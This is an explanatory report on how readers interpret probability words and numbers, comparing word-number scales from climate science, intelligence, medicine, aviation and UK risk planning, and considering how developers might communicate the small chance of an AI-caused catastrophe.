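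A listener who hasn't seen the chart may take "possible" to mean close to an even chance. The same person can even call an unlikely outcome "possible" and then give it an even chance. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) describes a climate study in which participants chose 45 cm as a "possible" rise in sea level, although only 10% of the projections showed it. When they were then asked for the chance of a 45 cm rise, they said 50%.

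Perhaps people mean "up to 45 cm", which would cover most of the range, so 50% would be less of a mistake. When the 2013 experiment offered participants modifiers, between 72% and 80% added "up to" to their "possible" sentences. But the 2023 paper tested this explanation directly and found that only a minority read such predictions as limits, and those who did gave no higher estimates than the rest.

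People can take "unlikely" to mean a value outside the range a chart shows. The last column of the table above comes from a task in which people saw projections of sea-level rise and chose a value that fitted each phrase. For "unlikely", 61% chose a rise outside the range shown. In the second experiment, the chart stated how many climate models predicted each value, and 60% still chose a value for "unlikely" that no model had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility". Misreading the chart doesn't explain this, because most participants (86%) answered every question about it correctly, and they chose extreme values as often as everyone else.

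These participants did not necessarily think such a rise was impossible, since the sea could rise further than any model predicted. But readers may wrongly infer from the word "unlikely" that no evidence supports the event. In this experiment, people who chose a value that no model had produced were also more likely to think that the speaker disagreed with other scientists (46%, compared with 30% of the rest).

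In a similar exercise, Teigen told a class about a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000, and asked them to complete "it is possible to win…". About 80% wrote $1,000, which a ticket has a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning. He then gave them "it is almost impossible to win…", and they smiled and wrote $1,000 again. This was a classroom demonstration, not a controlled experiment, but it shows how easily "possible" can describe a chance of 0.1%.

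When 114 people in Britain chose both the word and the value, only about 15% of their statements used an extreme value. Most statements described the most frequent outcome, though people still overestimated its probability. The attraction to extremes therefore seems to come from particular words, such as "possible" and "unlikely". The 2013 study did not find it when the sentence contained a numerical probability.

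Numbers don't remove every effect of context, though. Windschitl and Weber found in *The Interpretation of "Likely" Depends on the Context, but "70%" Is 70%* that context changed how certain people felt about an event even when the forecast gave a number. Labels matter at smaller chances too. In a study that Teigen's review describes, people knew that a medical procedure caused complications in 2 out of 1,000 patients, but they judged the complications to be worse when this was labeled a "high risk" rather than a "low risk".

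### One sentence about a catastrophe

Suppose a developer believes there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that its new model will help someone cause a catastrophe within a year. It writes, "It is very unlikely that this model could help someone cause a catastrophe."

Readers may attach a higher number to "very unlikely" when a developer uses it about a severe outcome than when they see it in a weather forecast. They would also read it as a higher chance if they suspected that the developer meant "unlikely" and had softened it to be polite. This politeness effect may be weaker than in the experiment with the family doctor, because "very unlikely" sounds less tactful than "possibly".

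The word "unlikely" tends to reassure readers because it leads them to think of reasons why the model won't help anyone cause a catastrophe, such as its safeguards. Saying "there is a very small chance that this model could help someone cause a catastrophe" would draw their attention to how it might happen, and they would probably be more willing to prepare for it.

The outcome readers picture could make them more or less worried. Teigen argues that "can" and "could" draw people's thoughts to the top of the range, so readers may picture the worst possible disaster and be alarmed. "Very unlikely" may then make that disaster seem too far-fetched to worry about, and readers may also overlook smaller, more probable disasters, such as an attack that kills a hundred people.

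No experiment described here combines all four effects, and none of the main ones tested a chance near 1 in 10,000. The phrases in the work on direction suggested chances of roughly 15–35%, and participants in the study of deafness and insomnia could not answer below 10%. It is also unclear how to scale the results down. In the deafness and insomnia study, severity raised the average answer from 59% to 67%, which is an increase of 8 percentage points, or about 14%. Raising a chance of 1 in 10,000 by 14% would make it about 1 in 8,800, which hardly matters, but adding 8 percentage points would make it about 1 in 12.

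## Do scales that tie each word to a range of numbers work?

The usual way to reduce such disagreement is to define the words with a word-number scale, a published list that ties each verbal probability to a range of numbers. Sherman Kent's five grades were an early example. In experiments, readers' interpretations are closer to the writer's meaning when the range appears beside the word, but a separate table of definitions barely helps. Researchers have shown this only for fairly large chances, however, and most of the official scales they tested have a single term for everything below 5%.

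### Where the scales stop

The table gives the lowest terms on four scales in current use.

| Scale | Lowest term | Range | Next standard term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN climate panel | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| US intelligence (Directive 203) | Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| UK intelligence | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
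| NATO intelligence | Highly unlikely | Below 10% | Unlikely | 10–40% |

The climate panel's ranges come from the 2010 guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues, which also lets authors use "extremely unlikely" for 0–5%. IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for a workshop held that February, still cites this guidance in explaining how authors qualify their findings. ODNI's Directive 203 lists the terms American analysts must use. The British ranges appear in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

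None of these scales distinguishes between very small chances. On the British scale, "remote chance" covers both 1 in 25 and 1 in 25 million. The American scale has no term for chances below 1%, so an analyst who puts a chance at 1 in 10,000 has to use a phrase whose official range starts a hundred times higher. This probably matters little in intelligence work, where nobody could tell a 1-in-1,000 chance of a coup from a 1-in-10,000 one, but the scales are a poor model for anyone who needs to state how far below 1% a risk is.

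The scales also conflict with one another. A 15% chance is "highly unlikely" on the British scale, "very unlikely" on the American one and "unlikely" on NATO's, although Britain and the United States both belong to NATO. A British analyst who calls an attack "highly unlikely" may mean a 20% chance, but a colleague who uses NATO's scale will take it to mean under 10%.

The climate panel's ranges overlap. A chance of 0.5% fits "unlikely" (0–33%), "very unlikely", "extremely unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely", so an author can pick any of the four and still follow the rules. Readers may not realise this. If a report uses "exceptionally unlikely" elsewhere, they may well assume that "very unlikely" means more than 1%.

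The UK government says its analysts use words rather than figures such as 55% because most of their judgments don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure would look too precise. In the climate panel's guidance, by contrast, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range without any of the defined terms whenever authors have enough information to give one. They also encourage authors to report numbers for improbable outcomes at the edges of a forecast, because such outcomes can do great damage.

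A scale can help only if writers follow it. ODNI requires American analysts to train in its standards every year, but The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece by a former analyst, describes a different practice. Of the thousands of assessments this person wrote and edited, only a tiny percentage used the official scale. The analyst found seven categories too fiddly and proposes four. This is one person's recollection, not an audit, but the climate panel has had similar trouble. Its authors have faced criticism for applying their terms inconsistently, according to Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*

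### How readers do with a scale in front of them

David Budescu and colleagues tested the climate panel's scale on members of the public. Participants read sentences from the panel's reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave their best estimate of the probability the authors meant. One group saw only the sentences, a second could also consult the panel's table of definitions, and a third saw the range in brackets after each phrase.

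*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar experiment on the American scale. The 924 participants, just over half of them Australian, read eight sentences from US intelligence reports. The researchers also tried showing the range in a note that appeared when the reader moved the mouse over the phrase. The table below gives the share of best estimates that fell within the official range in each experiment.

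| What readers saw | Climate panel's scale | US intelligence scale |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase only | 21% | 59% |
| Phrase, with a separate table of ranges | 19% | 64% |
| Phrase, with the range in a pop-up note | Not tested | 65% |
| Phrase, with the range in brackets | 30% | 82% |

In both experiments, brackets helped and a separate table made little difference. Budescu's group also found, in a much larger survey across 24 countries, that brackets raised agreement from 27% to 40%.

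The table fails partly because people often don't open it. In the 24-country survey, participants clicked on the link about one time in eight. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, 47% of those with a link to the table used it at least once, typically for only two of the eight sentences. A busy reader is even less likely to turn to definitions in an appendix than these participants, who were taking part in a study of what the words meant.

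Wintle and colleagues also asked people for the lowest and highest probability the writer might have meant, and measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone answered 1–15% for "very unlikely", officially 5–20%, the two ranges would share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% for phrases alone and 66% with the numbers in brackets. It was only 44% among people who opened the separate table, so people not opening the table explains only part of why it worked poorly.

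These results don't prove that brackets changed what people believed, because a participant asked to estimate what the authors meant by "very unlikely (5–20%)" can copy the numbers without thinking about the event. More surprisingly, 18% of best estimates still fell outside the range when it was printed in the sentence.

Agreement was far lower on the climate panel's scale. In one of Budescu's studies, the average estimate was 44% for "unlikely" and only 54% for "likely". The panel's overlapping ranges may have confused people. Participants also saw a table that gave some ranges as "<33%" or ">66%". Other research has found that readers do better when they see both ends, as in "0–33%", which is how the panel's own guidance writes them. Climate change is also a divisive subject, and participants' readings varied with their politics and their beliefs about it. Wintle and colleagues found no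 such link between politics and best estimates for sentences about intelligence. AI risk divides people too, so the climate results may be the better guide to how readers would interpret a scale for it.

Giving readers a range of numbers may make the word unnecessary. An experiment on NATO's scale tested this with 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. They saw the scale and then an analyst's forecast about the survival of 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast gave the probability as a word ("unlikely"), a range ("10%–40%") or both. Readers' interpretations matched the intended range equally well whether they saw the range alone or with the word, and much less well when they saw only the word.

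Participants who saw only a word gave a median estimate of about 50% for both "unlikely" and "likely", although they had seen the definitions moments before. Some of them seem to have used 50% to mean "I don't know". About 11% of the people who saw only a word gave 50% as their best, lowest and highest estimate, compared with 0.3% of those who saw numbers. They scored no worse than other participants on a test of numeracy, so their difficulty seems to have been with turning a word into a number at all.

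Printing a range beside the word can lead readers to mistake a definition for a forecast. Someone who reads "very unlikely (5–20%)" may think the analyst studied the case and concluded that the chance was between 5% and 20%. The analyst may have settled on 6%, and the brackets only show what the phrase means in every report. The problem is worse at the bottom of the climate panel's scale, where "exceptionally unlikely (0–1%)" could accompany an estimate of 1 in 200 or 1 in 10 million, and the reader can't tell which.

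### Scales built from readers' own usage

An organisation could define each phrase the way its readers already use it, instead of teaching them a new definition. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues used Americans' answers from the 24-country survey to find the probabilities at which people switch from one phrase to the next. For example, people are more likely to attach 10% to "very unlikely" than to "unlikely", but the reverse is true for 20%, so the researchers put the boundary at 15%.

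They then scored British and Australian answers against the new ranges. Between 40% and 43% of best estimates fell within them, compared with 25–27% for the panel's official ranges. Participants could consult the official table but had never seen the new one, so the improvement came entirely from fitting the scale to how people use the words.

But the new scale achieves this by defining "very unlikely" as 0–15%, while the official range ends at 10%. A wider range includes more people's answers but is less informative. People rarely use any phrase to mean a probability below 1%, so a scale fitted to their usage has no separate phrase for a chance of 1 in 10,000. The method suits forecasts of rainfall or elections, but a scale for catastrophic risks needs narrower ranges for small probabilities.

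Ho and colleagues repeated the exercise with professionals, building a scale from the answers of 34 Canadian military intelligence analysts and testing it on 27 British analysts. Their scale matched 79% of the British judgments, while the American scale matched 53%. The American scale's range for "remote chance", 1–5%, matched none of the British judgments of that phrase.

That zero is weaker evidence against the American scale than it seems, because the survey form offered no number between 1% and 5%. The analysts rated how well each phrase fitted 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. When the researchers shortened the list to five phrases, leaving out "remote chance" and "almost certain", the American scale matched 81% of judgments and the new one 79%. Most of the new scale's advantage therefore came from terms that the survey was too coarse to measure.

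The analysts' averages still suggest that experts may not share a meaning for low phrases. On average, the Canadians put "remote chance" at 28% and the British put it at 17%. The spread of answers was about as large as the average, so a few very high answers probably raised both figures. Even so, the Canadians did not rate "remote chance" as less likely than "very unlikely", which averaged 25.5%.

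None of these experiments shows whether a scale would work for chances below 1%. The lowest official range was 0–10% for Budescu's readers and 5–20% for the readers of intelligence reports, and nobody tested "exceptionally unlikely (0–1%)". Agreement would be a weak measure for that phrase anyway, because a reader who took it to mean 1% would count as correct even if the author meant one in a million. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some terms for narrow ranges such as 0–1%, but caution that readers would have to recognise those terms as the end of a fine-grained scale. They also describe a Canadian intelligence unit that printed numbers beside its words for eight years, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts resisted at first and then got used to it, but their scale ran in tenths, so the smallest chance they could express, other than zero, was 10%.

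### Side effects in drug leaflets

European medicine leaflets use a scale that goes much lower. A "very common" side effect affects more than 1 in 10 patients, a "common" one between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, an "uncommon" one between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, a "rare" one between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and a "very rare" one fewer than 1 in 10,000. Each term except "very common" and "very rare" covers a tenfold range, which is a sensible design for small chances.

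The words in these scales cause the trouble. In a drug leaflet, a side effect that affects 3% of patients is "common", but an American intelligence analyst would say an event with the same probability had "almost no chance" of happening. "Common" makes sense to a pharmacologist, who compares the side effect with others, but a patient who knows nothing about other drugs is likely to take the word in its everyday sense.

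Patients therefore overestimate the risks, as they did in both the statin trial and the English survey described earlier. The great majority of their errors were overestimates, which matters if a patient stops taking a useful drug as a result.

The European Medicines Agency therefore has companies print the number as well, in the form "rare: may affect up to 1 in 1,000 people". This resembles the brackets that worked in the experiments on intelligence reports, but it seems to work less well for medicines. In 2016, Knapp, Gardner and Woolf compared the combined format with the number alone in information about a cancer treatment. People overestimated the risks with both formats, but their estimates were far higher and varied more when the word was included.

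In the NATO experiment, by contrast, adding the word did no harm. One plausible reason is that NATO's range for "unlikely", 10–40%, is close to what people already mean by the word. "Common" suggests a higher chance than "up to 1 in 10", and it seems to raise readers' estimates even when the number is there. If so, adding a word would mislead readers most about tiny chances, where every ordinary word suggests a number that is much too high. An author who writes "very unlikely (about 1 in a million)" might do better to delete "very unlikely", though nobody has tested that phrase.

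The International Patient Decision Aid Standards, guidelines for materials that help patients choose between treatments, recommend giving figures instead of relying on words alone. Leaflets still use the words, perhaps because the words make convenient headings for long lists of side effects.

The European scale also has a useful category, "not known", for side effects whose frequency nobody can estimate from the available data, such as a reaction that a few doctors have reported since the drug went on sale. The regulator doesn't have to call such a reaction "very rare" merely because few reports exist. The climate panel and the intelligence agencies rate confidence separately for a similar purpose, but "not known" is shorter and easier for patients to understand.

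### Aircraft failures

Aviation regulators use "extremely improbable" for a chance of about one in a billion or less per hour of flight. The term belongs to a scale that engineers use when certifying large airliners. European and American guidance on the safety of aircraft systems defines each term on the scale both as a rate and as what an airline could expect to see.

| Term | Average chance per flight hour | Expected experience |
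|---|---|---|
| Probable | More than 1 in 100,000 | At least once in the life of each aircraft |
| Remote | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 | Unlikely in any one aircraft's life, but several times across many aircraft |
| Extremely remote | 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 million | A few times across all aircraft of the type |
| Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion or less | Never, in the whole life of every aircraft of the type |

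"Remote" here means at most 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. The same word means 1–5% in American intelligence, and the volunteers in Kucharski's quiz gave "remote chance" a median of 5%. A passenger on a one-hour flight who heard that an engine fault was "remote" and took this to mean a 5% chance would overestimate the risk by a factor of at least 5,000.

Each term is matched to a degree of harm. A failure that would only add to the crew's workload may be "remote", while one that would destroy the aircraft has to be "extremely improbable". The term is therefore a standard that the manufacturer must meet, and it does not depend on anyone's sense of what "improbable" means. Engineers show that a design meets the standard by combining the failure rates of its parts. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in a given hour is one in 10 billion.

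The one-in-a-billion figure comes from accident records. When regulators drew up the standard, airliners were having roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators required new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner might have about a hundred different failures that could destroy it, and divided the allowance among them to get one in a billion flight hours for each.

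Such a small rate still adds up over enough flights. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years will log 90 million hours. Over that time, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per hour has about a 9% chance of happening at least once. Both figures describe the same risk, and neither means much without the period it covers.

As well as setting a number, regulators forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. A sound calculation can also rest on wrong assumptions. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds if flight-control software on the 737 MAX activated unintentionally. Partly for that reason, it rated such an activation as less than catastrophic, so the strictest standard did not apply. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

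### Britain's register of national disasters

The UK National Risk Register lists disasters the government thinks the country should prepare for, such as pandemics, floods and terrorist attacks. It divides their likelihood into five bands. The band names in the table come from the Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF CRR Matrix* (2025), a chart that emergency planners in that English county use with the same bands.

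| Score | Likelihood | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Very low |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Low |
| 3 | 1–5% | Medium |
| 4 | 5–25% | High |
| 5 | Above 25% | Very high |

This scale uses two of its five bands for chances below 1%, which none of the intelligence scales does. Its names describe how likely a risk is compared with other disasters. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a future pandemic a likelihood of 5–25% and calls this "High". That seems a fair name for the chance of a national catastrophe, but a reader who read "high likelihood" in its usual sense would expect the pandemic to happen.

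Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* even gives the same band the opposite name, reporting the register's likelihood for certain cyber-attacks as "5-25% ('highly unlikely')". This is close to the British intelligence yardstick, where "highly unlikely" covers about 10–20%. Both names are defensible, so a journalist could choose either one, and readers of the two articles would get opposite impressions unless they noticed the numbers.

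The bands cover the next five years for accidents and natural disasters, but only two for malicious acts such as cyber-attacks, because threats from people change faster. A 0.2% chance over five years is roughly 1 in 2,500 a year, while the same chance over two years is 1 in 1,000 a year. One risk can therefore be 2.5 times as likely per year as another in the same box of the chart.

The register puts chances below 0.2% in a single band. The Record notes that a release of radiation from an overseas nuclear site fell in that band, but readers can't tell whether the government thought the chance was 1 in 600 or 1 in 60,000. According to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), planners excluded worst-case scenarios with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening over the next one to two years. If a cut-off of that size still applies, the lowest band covers a 200-fold range.

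The document then wrongly converts 1 in 100,000 to 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million. The correct figure is 0.001%. The mistake may not have affected anyone's planning, but it shows that specialists can be wrong by a factor of 100 when they convert a probability to a percentage. A reader who saw only the percentage would have had no reason to suspect an error.

### What the technical scales depend on

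The aviation scale has advantages that have little to do with its wording. The professionals who use it all know that its terms have technical definitions. Each figure is given per hour of flight, and the industry has decades of records on how often parts fail. No experiment described here tested how engineers read the phrases, which they hardly need to interpret when the calculation gives the number.

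Drug leaflets have a defined unit, one patient taking the drug, and data from trials and from reports after the drug goes on sale. But their readers aren't trained, so many overestimate the probabilities. The risk register has a fixed time window and readers whose job is to plan for emergencies. But national catastrophes are too rare to supply much data, so the register depends on expert judgment and uses wide ranges.

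Training also has limits. According to Wintle and colleagues, weather forecasters learn to associate particular numbers with particular phrases, but their interpretations of those phrases vary with context as much as other people's do. An official definition probably works best where the number appears in the documents people use, as in aircraft certification.

The risk of a catastrophe caused by AI currently meets none of the three conditions. Statements about it reach legislators, journalists and the public, who have not been trained to use any scale. There is also no agreed unit of exposure. A developer could state the chance per conversation, per year or over the lifetime of a model, and the choice can change the number enormously. If each conversation had a one-in-a-billion chance of helping to cause a disaster, and people held a billion conversations a day, we should expect one disaster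 a day on average.

A developer could fix both of these problems by stating the period and uses it means and including a number in the sentence. It can't fix the lack of data this way. No AI catastrophe has happened from which to calculate a rate, and a language model has no equivalent of a valve or sensor with a known failure rate. Every copy of a model also has the same flaws, so if two copies check each other, their failures aren't independent and an engineer can't multiply the two small chances together. People who want to misuse the system will look for its weak points, and new models replace old ones before a long record can build up.

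The British register avoids the problem by leaving AI off its likelihood scale. The UK government classes the "evolving impact" of AI as a chronic risk, like climate change, and assesses chronic risks differently from sudden disasters. Officials still consider how AI could worsen particular events, such as cyber-attacks. A company that calls the chance of an AI catastrophe "very low" is therefore rating a likelihood that the register does not rate. If the company borrowed a term from aviation, it would still lack the failure records that give the term its meaning.

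## Do people understand tiny chances better as numbers?

Numbers usually convey a writer's meaning more accurately than words do, and they can express chances for which English has no everyday term. But most people have little feel for the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. When researchers ask people to estimate a tiny chance, changing the format can shift the answer by several orders of magnitude.

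### One question, two answers

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) spent four months estimating and debating the chances of various catastrophes. The institute also put the questions to 912 college graduates. The graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts. For extinction caused by AI, the graduates' median was 2%, compared with 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the experts.

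The institute then surveyed people from the same sample again, using a different form. It showed them ten events with known chances, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in X for a "1-in-X" chance of human extinction. The median answer fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

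The two answers for extinction from any cause differ by a factor of 750,000. For today's population of about eight billion, a 5% chance means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1-in-15-million chance means about 530. A government that based its spending on expected deaths would choose very different budgets depending on which form it used.

The cause of the drop is unclear because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time. The participants had also seen the question before and may have thought harder about it the second time. Researchers could separate these effects by asking some people for percentages and others for odds, and showing the examples to only half of each group.

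Some evidence suggests that the examples affected people's answers. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director says that when the institute cut the lowest examples from the list, several participants chose the lowest one that remained. The bottom of the list worked rather like a response floor, although people were free to write a smaller chance. Karger thinks these participants may have been badly calibrated, or may just have wanted to say that the risk was very low. If they meant the latter, their answers were closer to a verbal probability than to an estimate.

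The format may have mattered too. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025) asked people in Scotland what number "likely" stood for in avalanche warnings. Among the public, 54% put it at 50% or less when they answered with a frequency, compared with 16–18% when they gave a percentage or rated their certainty from 0 to 100. That difference is far too small to explain a 750,000-fold drop, but the chances in that study were also much larger, so format might matter more for tiny ones. "1 in 1,000" may sound like a real danger even to people who would dismiss "0.1%" as almost nothing. If so, someone who wanted to call extinction very improbable would need to give a much smaller chance when writing odds than when writing a percentage.

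As of the 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the new form on superforecasters or experts. One of its employees, speaking personally, expected it to affect both groups less, because most of the experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are more used to handling probabilities. A smaller effect seems likely, but even a much smaller one could be important. A 100-fold reduction, for example, would lower the experts' median estimate for AI from 3% to 0.03%.

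Experience in public affairs does not make someone fluent in small probabilities. Karger recalls a New York Times podcast that asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction. By Karger's paraphrase, Khan said she was optimistic and then put the chance at perhaps 15%. Taken literally, that is only slightly lower than the chance of dying in a round of Russian roulette, but Khan seems to have used the number much as other people use "unlikely", to express a lack of great concern.

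### Ignoring small chances and exaggerating them

According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023), people mostly ignore a very unlikely event or treat its chance as zero, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. A homeowner may live beside a river for years without thinking about floods, then offer a high price for insurance when a researcher describes one. This makes small chances harder to study, because asking about an event people had ignored can lead them to overweight it.

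People can give a chance too much weight without overestimating it. Someone may know that a loss has a 1-in-1,000 chance and still act as if the chance were 1 in 100. Researchers can study such decisions by comparing what people would pay for insurance with the expected loss. If a house has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of $100,000 in damage, the expected loss is $100 a year.

*Valuing Insurance Against Small Probability Risks* (Mankaï, Marchand and Le, 2023) combined 38 studies of losses with a chance of 5% or less. On average, people were willing to pay 87% of the expected loss for insurance, or $87 to insure the house in the example. Standard economic theory predicts that a person who dislikes risk will pay more than $100, so the average suggests that people neglect small chances.

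However, few of the studies were close to that average. In about 71% of the results, people offered less than the expected loss, while in 14% they offered more than double the expected loss. The average offer was 64% of the expected loss in surveys, some of which gave no probability, and 146% in experiments, where researchers controlled the chances and losses. People also tended to offer more when they were told the probability. This fits the institute's account that people overlook small chances in ordinary life but exaggerate them when someone points them out.

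The surveys and experiments also differed in other ways, so the fit is not proof. People offered less to insure against disasters that strike a whole region at once (71% of the expected loss) than against losses that strike one household (167%), and the surveys and experiments may have covered different mixes of the two. People also offered much less in studies in China than in studies in Germany. Each result is a group average, so the wide spread of results doesn't show that individuals divide neatly into those who ignore small risks and those who exaggerate them.

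A low offer can also have causes that have nothing to do with probability. Mankaï and colleagues describe a model that splits the gap between a person's offer and the fair price into four parts:

offer − fair price = beliefs about the chance + attitude to losses + weight given to the chance + everything else

"Everything else" could include distrust of insurers or a shortage of cash. A homeowner who offers $60 might believe that the chance is lower than 1 in 1,000, accept the figure but give it little weight, or doubt that the insurer would pay.

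Stating the number doesn't always make people more cautious, either. Mankaï and colleagues cite a study by Abito and Salant (2019) in which giving people information about the probability of a loss lowered both their estimates and their offers. This could fit the general pattern if stating the number makes people more cautious when they had ignored the risk and less cautious when they had imagined a much larger one.

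### Percentages, odds and fixed denominators

The same chance can look very different in different formats. The table below shows five chances as odds, as percentages and as the expected number of cases among 100,000 people. The last column gives each one's position on a logarithmic scale, where every step down divides the chance by ten.

| Odds | Percentage | Cases per 100,000 people | Tenfold steps below certainty |
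|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 0.5% | 500 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 2,500 | 0.04% | 40 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 300,000 | 0.00033% | 0.33 | 5.5 |
| 1 in 15 million | 0.0000067% | 0.0067 | 7.2 |

Percentages with many decimal places are hard to read. A reader who misses one zero is wrong by a factor of ten, and specialists make worse mistakes, as the British planning document mentioned earlier shows. Some research suggests that people tend not to write percentages below 1% even when researchers tell them they can. If so, surveys that allow decimals may still miss very small chances.

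Odds avoid decimals, but a larger denominator means a smaller risk, so a reader comparing "1 in 2,500" with "1 in 200" has to remember that the first is safer. With a fixed denominator, these become 40 and 500 in 100,000, and the larger number is the larger risk. But no single denominator suits every chance. A 1-in-15-million chance becomes about 0.0067 in 100,000, which brings back the decimals.

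Writers should state whom a number covers and over what period, whichever format they choose. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient decision aids, warns against statements such as "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%". It recommends saying that 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes, or 10% of them, develop diabetes every year.

### Effects on accuracy

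People generally interpret probabilities more accurately when they are given as numbers than as words. Büchter and colleagues reviewed ten randomised trials of information about side effects and found that people gave higher estimates when the risk was in words. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), the experiment on NATO's scale in the previous section, also found better results with numbers. But people can still misjudge a risk given as a number, as when the patients who read "0.04%" answered 2.1% on average.

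In an experiment in *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (2026), people read four scenarios about side effects and estimated their own risk. In three of the four, they gave higher estimates when they read the chance as a frequency than when they read it as a percentage. The difference was larger for more probable side effects.

Participants also put their own risk above the stated chance. But they could not answer below 1%, which may have caused much of the error in two scenarios with smaller chances, 0.1% for a fictional painkiller and 0.01% for a diarrhoea medicine. Some people may also have had reason to think they were more prone to side effects than the average patient.

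*From numerical to empathy* (2025) compares "1 in X", percentages and "X in 100" in communication between doctors and patients. For small chances, people overestimated more with "1 in X" than with "X in 100". The gap was about 24 points on the study's measure of bias, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 43. Percentages also led to higher estimates than "X in 100", by about 14 points. For large chances, people who saw "1 in X" underestimated more than the others did.

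The two experiments seem to conflict on whether percentages or frequencies make people overestimate more. But "frequency" covers both "1 in 1,000" and "10 in 10,000", and people react differently to these two forms. So advice to "use frequencies" is too vague for someone writing a warning about a small risk.

### Effects on worry

The way a probability is written can make a risk feel larger, even to readers who could repeat the number correctly. Pighin (2023) describes earlier findings that people judge a chance to be higher, and say they would be more likely to act on it, when they see it as "1 in 200" rather than the equivalent "5 in 1,000". Psychologists call this the 1-in-X effect. One possible reason is that "1" makes readers picture a single victim, who could be them, while "5 in 1,000" makes them think of a crowd.

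The effect also appears outside health. In *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates*, 534 people judged the same increase in immigration. Among those who saw it as "1 in X", 76.5% called it high or very high, compared with 54.1% of those who saw it as a percentage. Nobody had to estimate anything, so faulty arithmetic can't explain the difference. However, immigration is a political subject, and judging an increase to be high is not the same as fearing it.

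The broadest evidence comes from Making Numbers Meaningful, a systematic review of ways to present health numbers. The review covers studies that compared at least two formats among adults without medical training, according to *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, a commentary on some of its findings. One of the review's papers, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), deals with messages that give a single probability, as warnings about a catastrophe usually do.

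Ancker and colleagues conclude that writing a probability as "1 in X" affects how large it seems and how people feel about it. So do anecdotes, wording that stresses losses or gains, and pictures that show the people affected but not the rest of the group. The evidence is far weaker that these choices change what people do or intend to do. A company that replaced "0.01%" with "1 in 10,000" might therefore worry its readers more without preparing them better.

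The 1-in-X format makes a stated chance seem larger to readers, but people in the tournament surveys gave smaller chances when they had to use it. Both results could occur because the format makes a risk sound alarming. Readers would then worry when they see "1 in 1,000", and people who want to express a negligible risk would write "1 in 10 million" instead. However, the examples on the survey form could have caused the survey result by themselves.

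### Logarithmic scales and familiar risks

An ordinary scale has almost no room for tiny chances. On a 10-centimetre line from 0 to 100%, 1% is a millimetre from zero, and 1 in 10,000 is a hundredth of a millimetre from zero. On a logarithmic scale, every factor of ten takes up the same space. If a 14-centimetre line runs from 1 in 10 million to certainty, each factor of ten takes up two centimetres, so people can easily mark 1 in 10,000 with a pencil.

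A logarithmic scale like this could introduce its own errors. Its middle is about 1 in 3,000, while the middle of a percentage scale is 50%. Some participants in the NATO experiment seem to have answered 50% when they didn't know. If people chose the middle of a logarithmic scale for the same reason, their answers would fall by a factor of about 1,600 even if their beliefs were the same. Readers might also think two neighbouring marks are nearly equal when one risk is ten times the other.

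Stan Pinsent, commenting on the post by Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, suggests asking for the order of magnitude first. A person would choose between ranges such as 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 and 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, then narrow the range. This would work much like a logarithmic scale, but nobody would have to read one. None of the experiments described above tested either method.

Another approach is to compare the chance with a familiar risk. Karger demonstrated this in the interview by asking Luisa Rodriguez to estimate the chance that an American will die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably killed more people and raised the guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000.

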